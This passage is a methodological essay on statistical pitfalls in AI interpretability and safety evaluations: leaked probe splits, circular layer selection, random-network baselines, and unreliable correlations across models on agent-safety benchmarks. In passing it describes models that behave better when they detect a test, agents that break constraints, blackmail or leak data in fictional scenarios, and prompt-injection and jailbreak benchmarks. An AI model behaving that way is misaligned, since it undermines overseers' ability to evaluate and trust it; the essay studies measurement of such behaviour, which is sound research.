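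For rare failures, a small effective sample can hide a large risk. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) notes that safety prompts often come from a modest number of templates. If a model produces no harmful answer to 300 independent prompts, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. If the prompts are ten variants each of 30 templates, with an ICC of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 55 independent prompts, and the limit rises to about 5%. The paper calls substituting the effective sample size a first-order heuristic and describes modeling how the failure rate varies as the better approach. With no failures, the evaluator cannot estimate the ICC from the data and has to assume a value.

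### Classifiers that recognise the response

Dependence can distort a probe's accuracy as well as its p-value. The psychologist who invented the school-lunch example demonstrated this with a small reasoning model that answered 50 multiple-choice questions. He recorded the hidden state at layer 10 for every token, more than 10,000 in total, and trained a simple classifier to tell which of the 50 responses a token came from. He used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests the classifier on each part after training it on the other four. The classifier was right over 90% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. He wondered whether his code had an error, because the accuracy was so high, but a different type of classifier still reached 65%.

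Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict from single tokens whether the model's final answer will be correct. If tokens from the same response are in both the training and the test data, the probe could score well by identifying the response and outputting its label, without having learned anything related to correctness.

Grouped cross-validation prevents this by keeping all the tokens from a response in the same part. How much it changes the result depends on the probe and the data. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested hallucination probes on questions about scientists. It measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For a Llama model, one type of probe had an AUC of 0.904 when questions about the same scientist could fall on both sides of the split, and 0.765 when they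 could not. Another method's AUC on the same model fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which looked for signs of corrupted reasoning, keeping variants of the same problem together changed the AUC by no more than 0.003 in any of five models.

Neighbouring positions in a text can leak information too. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used probes to read out a model's implied beliefs about a hidden process. The median R² was 0.986 on randomly chosen test positions and 0.976 on entirely new sequences. The drop is small, so the main finding stands. For one process, however, the stricter tests showed R² falling steadily as a parameter increased, which the random split had hidden.

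Leakage between training and test data can also push accuracy below chance. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) corrects two probes from its first version, both trained on pairs of replies in which people had preferred one. The first probe used the difference between the two replies, entered once in each direction, so a test row was often the exact negative of a training row. It scored a plausible-looking 84.5%. The second probe rated single replies and scored 21.75%, because it tended to give a test reply the label of its partner in the training data, which was always the opposite label.

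### Matching the remedy to the claim

The simplest remedy is to use one value per response. This works whenever each response has only one outcome value, as with the hedging ratings. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reduced 6,750 runs per model to one proportion for each of 225 short scenarios. Treating the runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

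The single value can also be a correlation. In the psychologist's own research, each of 20 responses came with two tables describing how its sentences influenced one another, and he wanted to know whether the tables agreed. Each table had between 1,000 and 40,000 entries. He imagined a case in which the correlation was positive in 11 responses and negative in nine. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 82% of the time. But if each response contributes 10,000 entries, pooling them treats the split as 110,000 points in favour and 90,000 against, which is about 45 standard errors from even. He instead calculated one correlation per response, and reported the average and that 18 of the 20 were positive. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 0.04% of the time.

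Grouped cross-validation corrects the inflated test accuracy of a trained probe, but it doesn't change the training, so the probe may still waste capacity on features peculiar to the training responses. Training on one token per response instead avoids both problems and takes little compute.

A mixed model keeps all the measurements and estimates the variation between groups. In its simplest form,

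yᵢⱼ = a + b·xᵢⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where uⱼ is a shift shared by every measurement in group j and eᵢⱼ is the remaining noise. It suits data with unequal groups, several predictors or more than one kind of grouping, such as prompts and models. *Who Gets Named* used a version for yes-or-no outcomes with a shift for each prompt. The model has to match the claim, though. The slope b blends the relationship within groups with the relationship between them unless the researcher adds each group's average x as a second predictor. If the slope itself varies between groups, the model needs a term for that as well, or its interval for b will be too narrow.

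The cluster bootstrap suits statistics whose uncertainty has no convenient formula, such as a rank correlation or a ranking of models. The researcher draws whole groups at random with replacement, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this thousands of times. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) used it to test a ranking of eight models by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt. Across resamples of the prompts, the two worst models kept their ranks in 99% and 86% of the repetitions. The middle four kept theirs in 27% to 48%, and the top two in only 68%, so the ranking could identify the worst model but not reliably the best.

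The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of groups. The team's five subjects fall in the same order on both variables, so any selection of them does too. Every bootstrap sample has ρ = 1, except the one in 625 that draws the same subject five times, so the resulting "95% interval" runs from 1 to 1.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

All these methods assume that the study sampled several of the things its conclusions are meant to cover. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the error researchers make when they overlook this assumption for words. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells his example, which Coleman had proposed in 1964. Suppose people are equally good at spelling nouns and verbs. One experimenter picks a fixed list of each, tests many participants and finds that nouns are significantly easier. Another picks different lists and finds the opposite. Both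 results would replicate with new participants and the same lists, because some lists are easier than others, but neither supports a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy because the experimenters treated their participants as a sample but treated the words they tested as the whole language. An analysis treats a fixed effect as constant across everything the claim covers, while it lets a random effect vary from one sampled case to another.

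Ball and colleagues applied the idea to prompts. They asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list of two kinds of item, with 500 random lists per condition. The question came before the list in one wording and after it in the other.

| List length | Question first | Question last | Question first, different words | Question first, counted word more frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 91.2% | 70.2% |
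| 20 | 48.2% | 76.2% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 30 | 12.4% | 43.6% | 7.4% | 19.0% |

For lists of 20, the usual margin of error around the 48.2% accuracy is 4.4 percentage points, but moving the question to the end raised accuracy by 28 points. That margin covers only new lists in the same format with the same wording, and testing more lists would not extend it to new wordings. GPT-4 is long outdated, so the accuracies matter little, but applying the margin to other wordings would be a mistake with any model.

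Testing two wordings can show that wording matters, but two are too few to measure how much results vary between wordings. With results of 48.2% and 76.2%, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average over all wordings would be wider than the scale from 0 to 100%. A claim about counting in general requires a sample of wordings, words and frequencies, with each wording counted as one observation.

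Conversely, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a study with a single output per prompt can mistake random variation between outputs for an effect of the prompt. Sampling each prompt several times separates the two, but additional samples reduce the variance only up to a point. In an example by Miller where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and unlimited answers cut it by two-thirds. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

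*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that repeated completions from one model may be independent draws from that model's outputs but are not equivalent to responses from different human participants. A thousand completions can establish what that model does, but they are a sample of one for a claim about language models in general.

### Circular analysis

A correlation that was selected for being high can be inflated even when the observations are independent. In circular analysis, researchers choose a layer, feature or brain region because it correlates with some outcome, then report that correlation from the same data. The search over 30 layers for a perfect ordering was a small example.

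The best-known examples come from brain imaging. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures a signal related to blood flow in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that many published correlations between brain activity and personality seemed too high to be possible. They estimated the reliability of personality scales at no more than about 0.8 and of voxel measurements at about 0.7. Under Spearman's formula, even a perfect relationship would then show an observed correlation of at most about 0.74, but some studies had reported 0.88 or 0.96.

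"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and those behind 53 answered. In 28 of the articles, the researchers had correlated activity in each voxel with a personality measure, then reported the correlation only for voxels where it exceeded a threshold.

Vul and colleagues showed the effect by simulating experiments with ten participants and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. At a threshold of p < 0.01 for a positive correlation, about 100 voxels pass by chance, each with a correlation above 0.71 with the personality score. Averaging the activity of these voxels raises the correlation to more than 0.99, even though none of them is related to the score. This happens because the researcher picked voxels that rise with the score, so the average keeps that shared trend,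 while their other fluctuations are independent and largely cancel. The resulting scatter plot has no outliers and looks entirely convincing.

Searches in interpretability can be of similar size. With 16,000 independent, irrelevant features and 20 prompts, the strongest correlation between a feature and a given outcome would typically be close to 0.8, either positive or negative.

The critics disputed how much harm this had done. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), a reply by Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, argued that searching the whole brain is a valid one-step test of where a correlation exists, and that the reported values only described the regions that had passed. Using the survey's own data, they estimated that the correlations were inflated by about 0.12 on average, and they showed that noise alone would rarely produce large correlations at typical sample sizes.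 Nichols and Poline's *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009) also called Vul et al.'s argument overstated, since the field already knew about the problem of multiple tests.

In *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. With 18 participants, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to reach p < 0.001. If the true correlation is 0.3, only studies that estimate it at more than twice its true value will detect it.

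In their *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009), Vul and colleagues noted that every commentator accepted that the inflation occurs. Vul and colleagues in turn accepted that a properly corrected search can show that a correlation is not zero. But they quoted articles that had relied on the size of the correlations, including one that compared 74% of variance explained by a brain region with 16% explained by a questionnaire. Of the 78 correlations above their ceiling of 0.74, 66 came from circular analyses. They rejected any average correction, because the inflation depends on the unknown true effect. In the only reanalysis they knew of, using some scanning runs to select the voxels and others to measure the correlation reduced it from about 0.81 to about 0.56, which roughly halves the variance explained.

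Correcting for the number of tests guards against overstating a correlation's significance, but not its size. To avoid overstating the size, researchers have to select and measure on different data, for example by choosing the layer on half the prompts and calculating the correlation on the other half. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this repeatedly with nested cross-validation. It selects a layer by cross-validation within each training set, then scores the chosen probe on held-out data. The probe's AUC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a baseline that used only prompt length.

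The two halves of the split must also be independent. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) found that accuracy at one layer was 0.244 when matched pairs of examples were divided between the halves, and 0.56 when each pair was kept together. Because of this leakage, the 0.244 figure would have been meaningless as a basis for choosing a layer.

### Findings in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without correction for multiple tests found voxels that appeared to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing all its trained weights with random numbers, which removes everything it learned in training.

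The researchers ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through the random network and averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens. At every layer, they calculated the principal components, the directions along which the averages vary most, and correlated each component with whether the review was positive. Several of these correlations had p < 0.05. They also trained a simple probe at each layer, which predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation.

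The correlations could easily be due to chance. With 300 sentences, a correlation of 0.11 is enough for p < 0.05, and about one in 20 unrelated components will reach it. A Bonferroni correction for 100 tests would raise the threshold to 0.20. The paper deliberately omits this correction and states that these weak correlations would probably not survive it.

The probe's accuracy is harder to dismiss, because a random network does not erase its input. Each word still gets its own vector, and the sentence average still contains some information about which words occurred. A probe can learn that some of those words are common in bad reviews. Its accuracy may be real, and a correction for multiple tests would not remove it, but it does not show that the network computed the sentiment.

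To separate the two, the researchers compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 randomised copies, this time using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. The trained model's advantage over those networks did grow in later layers, so this is weak evidence that training adds nothing. In part-of-speech labelling, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

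Another test used a small model, Pythia, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors at the model's input already gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through randomised layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model predicted location clearly better than its random copies, so here the comparison supported a claim that the model computes something about geography. The gain was much smaller than a comparison with random guessing would have suggested.

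Researchers have found similar results for sparse autoencoders, a common type of auxiliary network for picking out features. Like Quirke and colleagues, they scored features by how well short descriptions predicted their activity. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders trained on random networks often scored about as well as those trained on real ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) kept the language model intact and instead froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. The frozen versions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. Even when a random projection determined where each feature was active, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. A high average score can therefore reflect regularities in the text, and only the margin over a randomised version is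 evidence about what the model learned.

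## Correlations across AI models in safety evaluations

In many safety evaluations, each point on the scatter plot is one model. Researchers might run 20 models on two benchmarks and report the correlation between the scores. Each score can be very precise because it averages thousands of answers, but the sample size for the correlation is still 20. The effective sample size is usually smaller, because many of the models are related.

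### Families, developers and shared mistakes

Developers often release a model in several sizes trained on similar data, and others fine-tune the public versions. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture, which fall into six lines of descent, each starting from a model trained from scratch. If fine-tuning changed their scores only slightly, a correlation across the 21 models could rest on as few as six independent cases.

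Linguists face the same problem because languages inherit features from common ancestors. *Computational Typology* (2025) handles it with a model that gives each language family a shared component and each language a component of its own. In one analysis, the type of affixes a language uses correlated with its type of adpositions (prepositions or postpositions) across families. The analysis was inconclusive about whether the two also correlated within families.

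Models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they chose at random among three wrong options. Some of that gap arises because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Two models that independently chose the wrong options with probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15% would agree 54% of the time.

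Comparing pairs of models gives better evidence of dependence. In a second dataset of 349 models, Kim and colleagues found that agreement was about 7 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and 8 points higher when they had the same base architecture. Agreement also rose with accuracy, even between models with different developers and architectures, so independence may be lowest among the most capable models.

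This dependence reduces the value of asking several models the same question. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. By the design-effect formula, three forecasters with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used the same formula to estimate that five models' classifications were worth about 1.6 independent ones.

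The design effect also applies to correlations across models, with developers as the groups, and it depends on how similar the scores of models from the same developer are. Suppose a study tests five models from each of four developers, and the ICC within developers is 0.7 for both scores. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 2.96, so the 20 models provide about as much information as seven independent ones. A correlation across seven independent models has to reach 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.44 for 20.

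### General capability as a common cause

Even with plenty of independent models, two safety scores can correlate because both depend on general capability, the broad skill that tests of knowledge and reasoning have in common. If the scores have correlations of a and b with capability, and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other is

r = a × b.

With a and b both at 0.8, r is 0.64.

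Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks follow capability. They used the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks as a single capability score and calculated its Spearman correlation with safety benchmarks across 26 chat models. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which an AI judge grades conversations, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two replies. Capability alone would therefore give these two measures of alignment with human preferences a correlation of about 0.49.

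Ren and colleagues noted that the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.675 with one another. That figure makes MT-Bench's correlation of 0.79 with the combined capability score look more remarkable than it is, because a combined score is less noisy than a single benchmark and correlations with it are therefore higher. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance in the capability benchmarks, which implies that a typical one had a correlation of about √0.708, or 0.84, with the combined score, slightly higher than MT-Bench's. The MT-Bench result still supports their main warning that a developer could present a gain in capability as progress on safety.

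A partial correlation removes the part that capability explains:

partial r = (r − ab)/√[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

In the example where a and b are 0.8 and r is 0.64, the partial correlation is correctly zero, because only capability connects the two scores. But the adjustment fully removes the effect of capability only if capability is measured without error. If the measure has a reliability of 0.8, the observed values of a and b fall to 0.72 and the partial correlation rises to 0.26.

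### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether developers can substitute one agent-safety benchmark for another when ranking models. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025: six from OpenAI, three each from Meta, Qwen and Mistral, two each from DeepSeek and Amazon, and one each from Anthropic, Google and Cohere.

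| Benchmark | What the model does | Items | Models with usable scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Judges whether records of agents' actions are unsafe | 571 | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Uses tools whose output contains planted instructions | 300 | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Receives requests for harmful tasks with several steps | 44 | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Works in a simulated environment with planted instructions | 100 | 5 |

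Wang and colleagues used each benchmark's official code and scoring. To measure capability, they gave the models 500 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 198 from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They calculated Spearman correlations throughout. Eighteen models had scores on all of the first three benchmarks.

Two of the early correlations almost disappeared as the panel of models grew. When the panel had seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to have lower specificity on R-Judge, meaning that they wrongly called more harmless records unsafe. This looked like a trade-off, which overcaution might explain.

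| Scores compared | Early correlation | Later correlation |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | +0.02 (18 models) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | +0.85 (9 models) | +0.16 (20 models) |

When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. This is close to the share expected by chance. Of the 5,040 possible orders of seven unrelated values, 27% give a correlation at least that strong, and 14% give one of 0.64 or stronger.

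The drop from 0.85 to 0.16 is harder to attribute to chance alone, because 0.16 falls below the standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.85 with nine models, which runs from 0.43 to 0.97. That interval assumes the nine models are independent draws from the same population as the later models, which is doubtful when several share a developer. The researchers also replaced developers' published capability scores with their own measurements during the project, which may have contributed to the drop.

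Leaving out each of the eight developers in turn also moves the correlation, from +0.02 to values between −0.22 and +0.39. In a recalculation from the published scores, leaving out Meta's three models gives the highest value and leaving out OpenAI's six gives the lowest. Meta's two Llama 3.1 models labeled nearly every record unsafe but were among the safest on AgentHarm. One of them, the small Llama-3.1-8B, had the best AgentHarm score, perhaps partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe.

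Most of the instability came from the choice of models. On each of the three benchmarks, scores from random halves of the items agreed closely, with a reliability of at least 0.96, so testing the same models on more prompts would not have helped much.

Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability also depends on which of its scores a researcher uses. Its official score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while the correlation for specificity, calculated from the same answers, was 0.16.

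Capability was not consistently related to safety. It correlated at +0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. If capability were the only link between these two outcomes, they would correlate at −0.26, which could look like a trade-off between usefulness and safety. When Wang and colleagues expanded the panel to 40 models, capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, and among the 19 new models it was +0.07. The interval for the change included zero, so they could not establish that newer models differ from older ones.

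Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from +0.71 for Anthropic's five models to −1.00 for Mistral's four. The perfect correlation means little because three developers had four models each. If capability and safety were unrelated, at least one of the three would still show a perfect correlation, positive or negative, 23% of the time.

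Among 33 models from seven developers, differences between developers still accounted for about 34% of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks and 57% of the variation in resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) after adjusting for capability. If these shares are used as intraclass correlations (ICCs) in the design-effect formula, a correlation between the two outcomes would have an effective sample size of about 19 models.

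AgentHarm safety had a stronger association with jailbreak resistance, with a correlation of +0.72 across 19 models after adjustment for capability. Resampling whole developers gave an interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues treated the result as agreement between two measures of the same behaviour, not as evidence of general safety. Three of the 22 models had no usable AgentHarm score. Two of those three had capability scores, and if both had been very safe, the interval would have included zero.

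The audit has other limits. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and measured capability only with knowledge and science questions, which do not test planning or tool use. They planned later stages after seeing earlier results and call all the analyses exploratory. On InjecAgent, the share of usable answers ranged from 39% to 100% across models and tended to be higher for more capable ones. The near-zero correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm is also imprecise. Even if the 18 models were independent, its confidence interval would run from about −0.45 to 0.48, so a moderate relationship is possible in either direction.

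### Evaluation awareness and model size

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave better during a safety evaluation than afterwards. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that this awareness follows a power law in model size, meaning that it is proportional to a fixed power of the number of parameters and forms a straight line when plotted on logarithmic axes.

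At every layer, they built a probe from the difference between the average activations on test-like and deployment-like prompts. They then tested the probes on 400 prompts from another dataset and measured how far each probe's AUC was from 0.5, the value expected from random guessing. The plot shows each model's result at its best layer.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used the same two datasets with 11 models and found no such law. The two studies sampled model families very differently.

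| Family | Sizes in Chaudhary and colleagues | Sizes in Manek |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5 (Gemma 3) | 3 (Gemma 2) |
| Llama | 2 (Llama 3.1) | 2 (Llama 3.2) |
| Phi-3 | 2 | none |
| GPT-OSS | 1 | none |
| Qwen 2.5 | left out of the main analysis | 6 |

Chaudhary and colleagues report a total of 15 models from four families, but list only ten models in those families. A family with one size can't show a trend, and a line fits any two sizes exactly. Only Gemma 3, with five, has enough sizes to test the shape of the curve within a family, and its largest model had an unusual pattern across layers.

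In Manek's Qwen 2.5 models, the best AUC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. The Spearman correlation between AUC and size is −0.09. In the three Gemma 2 models, the AUC fell from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586 as size increased. With 200 prompts of each kind, these AUCs have standard errors of about 0.025, so the larger differences are unlikely to be noise from the choice of prompts. But a perfect decreasing order across only three models is weak evidence that awareness generally declines with size in Gemma models. Pooling all 11 models gives a correlation of −0.52, roughly the opposite of the earlier claim.

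Differences in method could explain some of the disagreement. The studies used different generations of Gemma and Llama. Chaudhary and colleagues counted distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a layer with an AUC of 0.2 scored as well as one with 0.8, whereas Manek took the highest AUC. Prompt format also matters, since Chaudhary and colleagues got a much stronger signal from GPT-OSS with the default chat template than with two alternatives. Both studies chose the best layer using the same prompts they scored it on. Larger models usually have more layers, and so more chances for one to score high, which would favour a rising trend.

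Both studies found that awareness did not rise with size in Qwen 2.5, the only model family they share. Chaudhary and colleagues reported this in an appendix and excluded the family because its pattern was anomalous and because earlier work suggested that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. Manek checked the awareness prompts themselves and found no sign that the models had memorised them. Excluding a family partly because of its results makes the remaining trend look more general than it is.

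*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) is a better-sampled test of whether probes improve with model size. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models: seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, four each of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, three of Ministral 3 and two of OLMo 3. Their six tasks include recognising false statements, sycophancy and jailbreaks, but not evaluation awareness. With a million labelled examples, probe error (1 − AUC) fell as a power law within each family. In recognising false statements, each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen 3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral 3, so no single curve fitted every family.

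Laws fitted to a family's smaller models also predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the last two models. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to existing points, but the test covers only Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 because the other two families had fewer than four sizes.

Qwen 2.5 followed a smooth law here, so its irregular pattern in Manek's study may not be a general property of the family. The pattern could be specific to evaluation awareness or to the probes, which Manek built from only 203 pairs of prompts. Wu and Wei found that smaller models need many more labels before a probe works well. By their formula for recognising false statements in Qwen 2.5, a probe trained on 400 labels would have an AUC about seven times as far from 0.5 in the 32-billion-parameter model as in the 0.5-billion one. With a million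 labels, the ratio would be only 1.3. In a study with few labels, AUC may therefore rise steeply with model size partly because probes for larger models need less training data. That would help explain the upward trend in the first study, but it makes the lack of one in Manek's Qwen models more puzzling.

### Outlying systems

A correlation across models can also depend on one or two models that differ greatly from the rest. Suppose 20 models have unrelated scores on two benchmarks, and a researcher adds two models that score far below the others on both. The Pearson correlation rises from 0 to about 0.67 if the added models are five standard deviations below the others' mean, and to 0.89 if they are ten below. The Spearman correlation is only about 0.25 in both cases, because ranks don't reflect the size of the gap.

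Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) documented this problem in machine translation. Their paper, *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed a 2019 competition that compared automatic measures of translation quality with human ratings. Across 22 English–German systems, a measure called YiSi-2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the human ratings. Without two outlying systems, the correlation was −0.01. YiSi-2 was therefore useful for identifying a very bad system, but not for choosing among the other 20.

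Outliers can also hide a relationship. For Gujarati–English, YiSi-2's correlation with human ratings across 11 systems was −0.57, but it rose to 0.82 when one outlier was removed. Mathur and colleagues identified outliers by their human ratings alone, so they would not discard a system merely because the automatic measure had misjudged it. They cautioned against reporting only the correlation without outliers, since an error on a very bad system is a real failure of the measure.

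They found that correlations across small sets of similar systems were just as unreliable. For German–English translation, the widely used metric BLEU had a correlation of 1 with human ratings among the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 among the top four, even though the two sets share three systems.

### Comparisons of 12 and 13 models

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on four benchmarks: AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break constraints to reach a target. It measured agreement among the benchmarks' rankings of the models with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings match. For the 11 models with complete data, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94).

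Four unrelated rankings would give an average W of 0.25, so 0.10 is slightly less agreement than expected by chance. It corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of −0.2 between pairs of benchmarks. But InjecAgent contributed almost nothing to the comparison, because ten of the 11 models had no failures on it and the other, Grok 4.20, failed one case in 50. The result therefore depends on the other three benchmarks and cannot show whether InjecAgent agrees with them.

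The strongest rank correlation between two benchmarks was between failures on AgentDojo and on ODCV-Bench (Kendall's tau = −0.53). It was not significant after correction for six comparisons (uncorrected p = 0.016). Grok 4.20 had the fewest failures on AgentDojo and the most on ODCV-Bench, but it explains only part of the correlation, which is still about −0.44 when calculated from the published scores without it.

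In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined five benchmarks of harmful requests using 13 open models. Four of the models were standard instruction-tuned models, three were "abliterated" versions, altered to stop them refusing, and six were other fine-tunes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell scored the answers to every benchmark's prompts with every benchmark's scoring method. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, while one finance model in the middle moved across nine rank positions.

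Agreement between benchmarks varied by type of harm, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy. The three abliterated models probably raise these correlations. If all three came last on two benchmarks and the other ten models were in unrelated orders, the correlation would still be about 0.54. Such a correlation would suggest that the benchmarks can detect a model without safeguards, but it would be little evidence of how well they agree on ordinary models.

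Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared different harms within the same benchmark. Fraud had an average correlation of 0.81 with the other categories, nearly as high as the 0.84 between different benchmarks' measures of fraud. Most of the agreement on fraud may therefore come from models' general willingness to answer harmful requests. Like capability, this willingness is a common cause, and adjusting for MMLU scores would not necessarily remove its effect.

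### When a correlation across models is informative

A correlation across models is most useful for claims about models similar to those in the sample. A regulator who wants to identify models without safeguards can learn from a sample that includes abliterated models. A company choosing among five leading models needs to know whether the correlation holds among leading models, and five are too few to establish that.

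For a broader claim, the relationship should hold across several developers, and still hold when any one of them is removed. If the claim is about what happens as a developer scales up a model, the relationship should also hold within model families. Correct predictions for models left out of the analysis are even better evidence, as in Wu and Wei's tests on the next larger model size.

Two models can be enough to show that one benchmark cannot replace another. On ODCV-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 broke constraints in 12% of runs and Grok 4.20 in 67%. On AgentDojo, planted instructions succeeded against Claude in every test and against Grok in 40%. The 95% intervals are far apart on both benchmarks, so the ranking of these two models depends on which benchmark is used.

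Even a strong correlation between capability and safety scores across many independent developers would not show the cause, because developers who build more capable models may also spend more on safety training. To find out whether capability changes a safety score, researchers would have to train models that differ in capability and as little else as possible. Bao and colleagues took a similar approach to harmful fine-tuning with their pairs of models.

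## A worked case: emotion vectors and model preferences

Steering takes less compute than training pairs of models to isolate one cause, and researchers who steer with many vectors can correlate the effects with a prediction, as Sofroniew and colleagues did in their April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across 35 emotion vectors, they found a correlation of 0.85 between how closely a vector's activity tracks the model's preferences and how much steering with that vector changes them. Hong (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* and found a correlation of −0.962.

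### From pairwise choices to 35 points

The study used 64 activities in eight categories, from explaining science in simple terms to planning a terrorist attack. For each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, the researchers asked the model which activity it would prefer and compared the scores it gave the answers A and B. They turned these comparisons into an Elo score for each activity. Elo is a rating method from chess in which the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser. The Elo scores ranged from 521 to 2,885.

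Next, the researchers asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly each of the 171 emotion vectors activated on the words describing that activity. Across the 64 activities, the correlation between a vector's activation and Elo was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile".

For the steering experiment, the researchers split the activities into 32 to steer and 32 controls. They added one emotion vector to the hidden states wherever a steered activity appeared, left the controls alone, and reran all the comparisons. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. They repeated this for 35 vectors and compared each vector's average effect with its original correlation.

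| Result | One point stands for | Points | What went into each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.71 and −0.74 | An activity | 64 | A probe score and an Elo score from 126 comparisons |
| +212 and −303 | A steered activity | 32 | Its Elo scores before and after steering |
| r = 0.85 | An emotion vector | 35 | A correlation across 64 activities and an average of 32 Elo changes |

Each of the 35 points therefore hides 32 changes, some of which could run against the average.

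### What the categories contribute

Sofroniew and colleagues plotted the 64 activities individually, so averaging did not produce the correlation of 0.71. But the activities come from eight categories that differ greatly. An appendix lists each activity's category, Elo score and probe scores, and the following figures are calculated from that list.

| Category | Average Elo | Average "blissful" score | Correlation among its eight activities |
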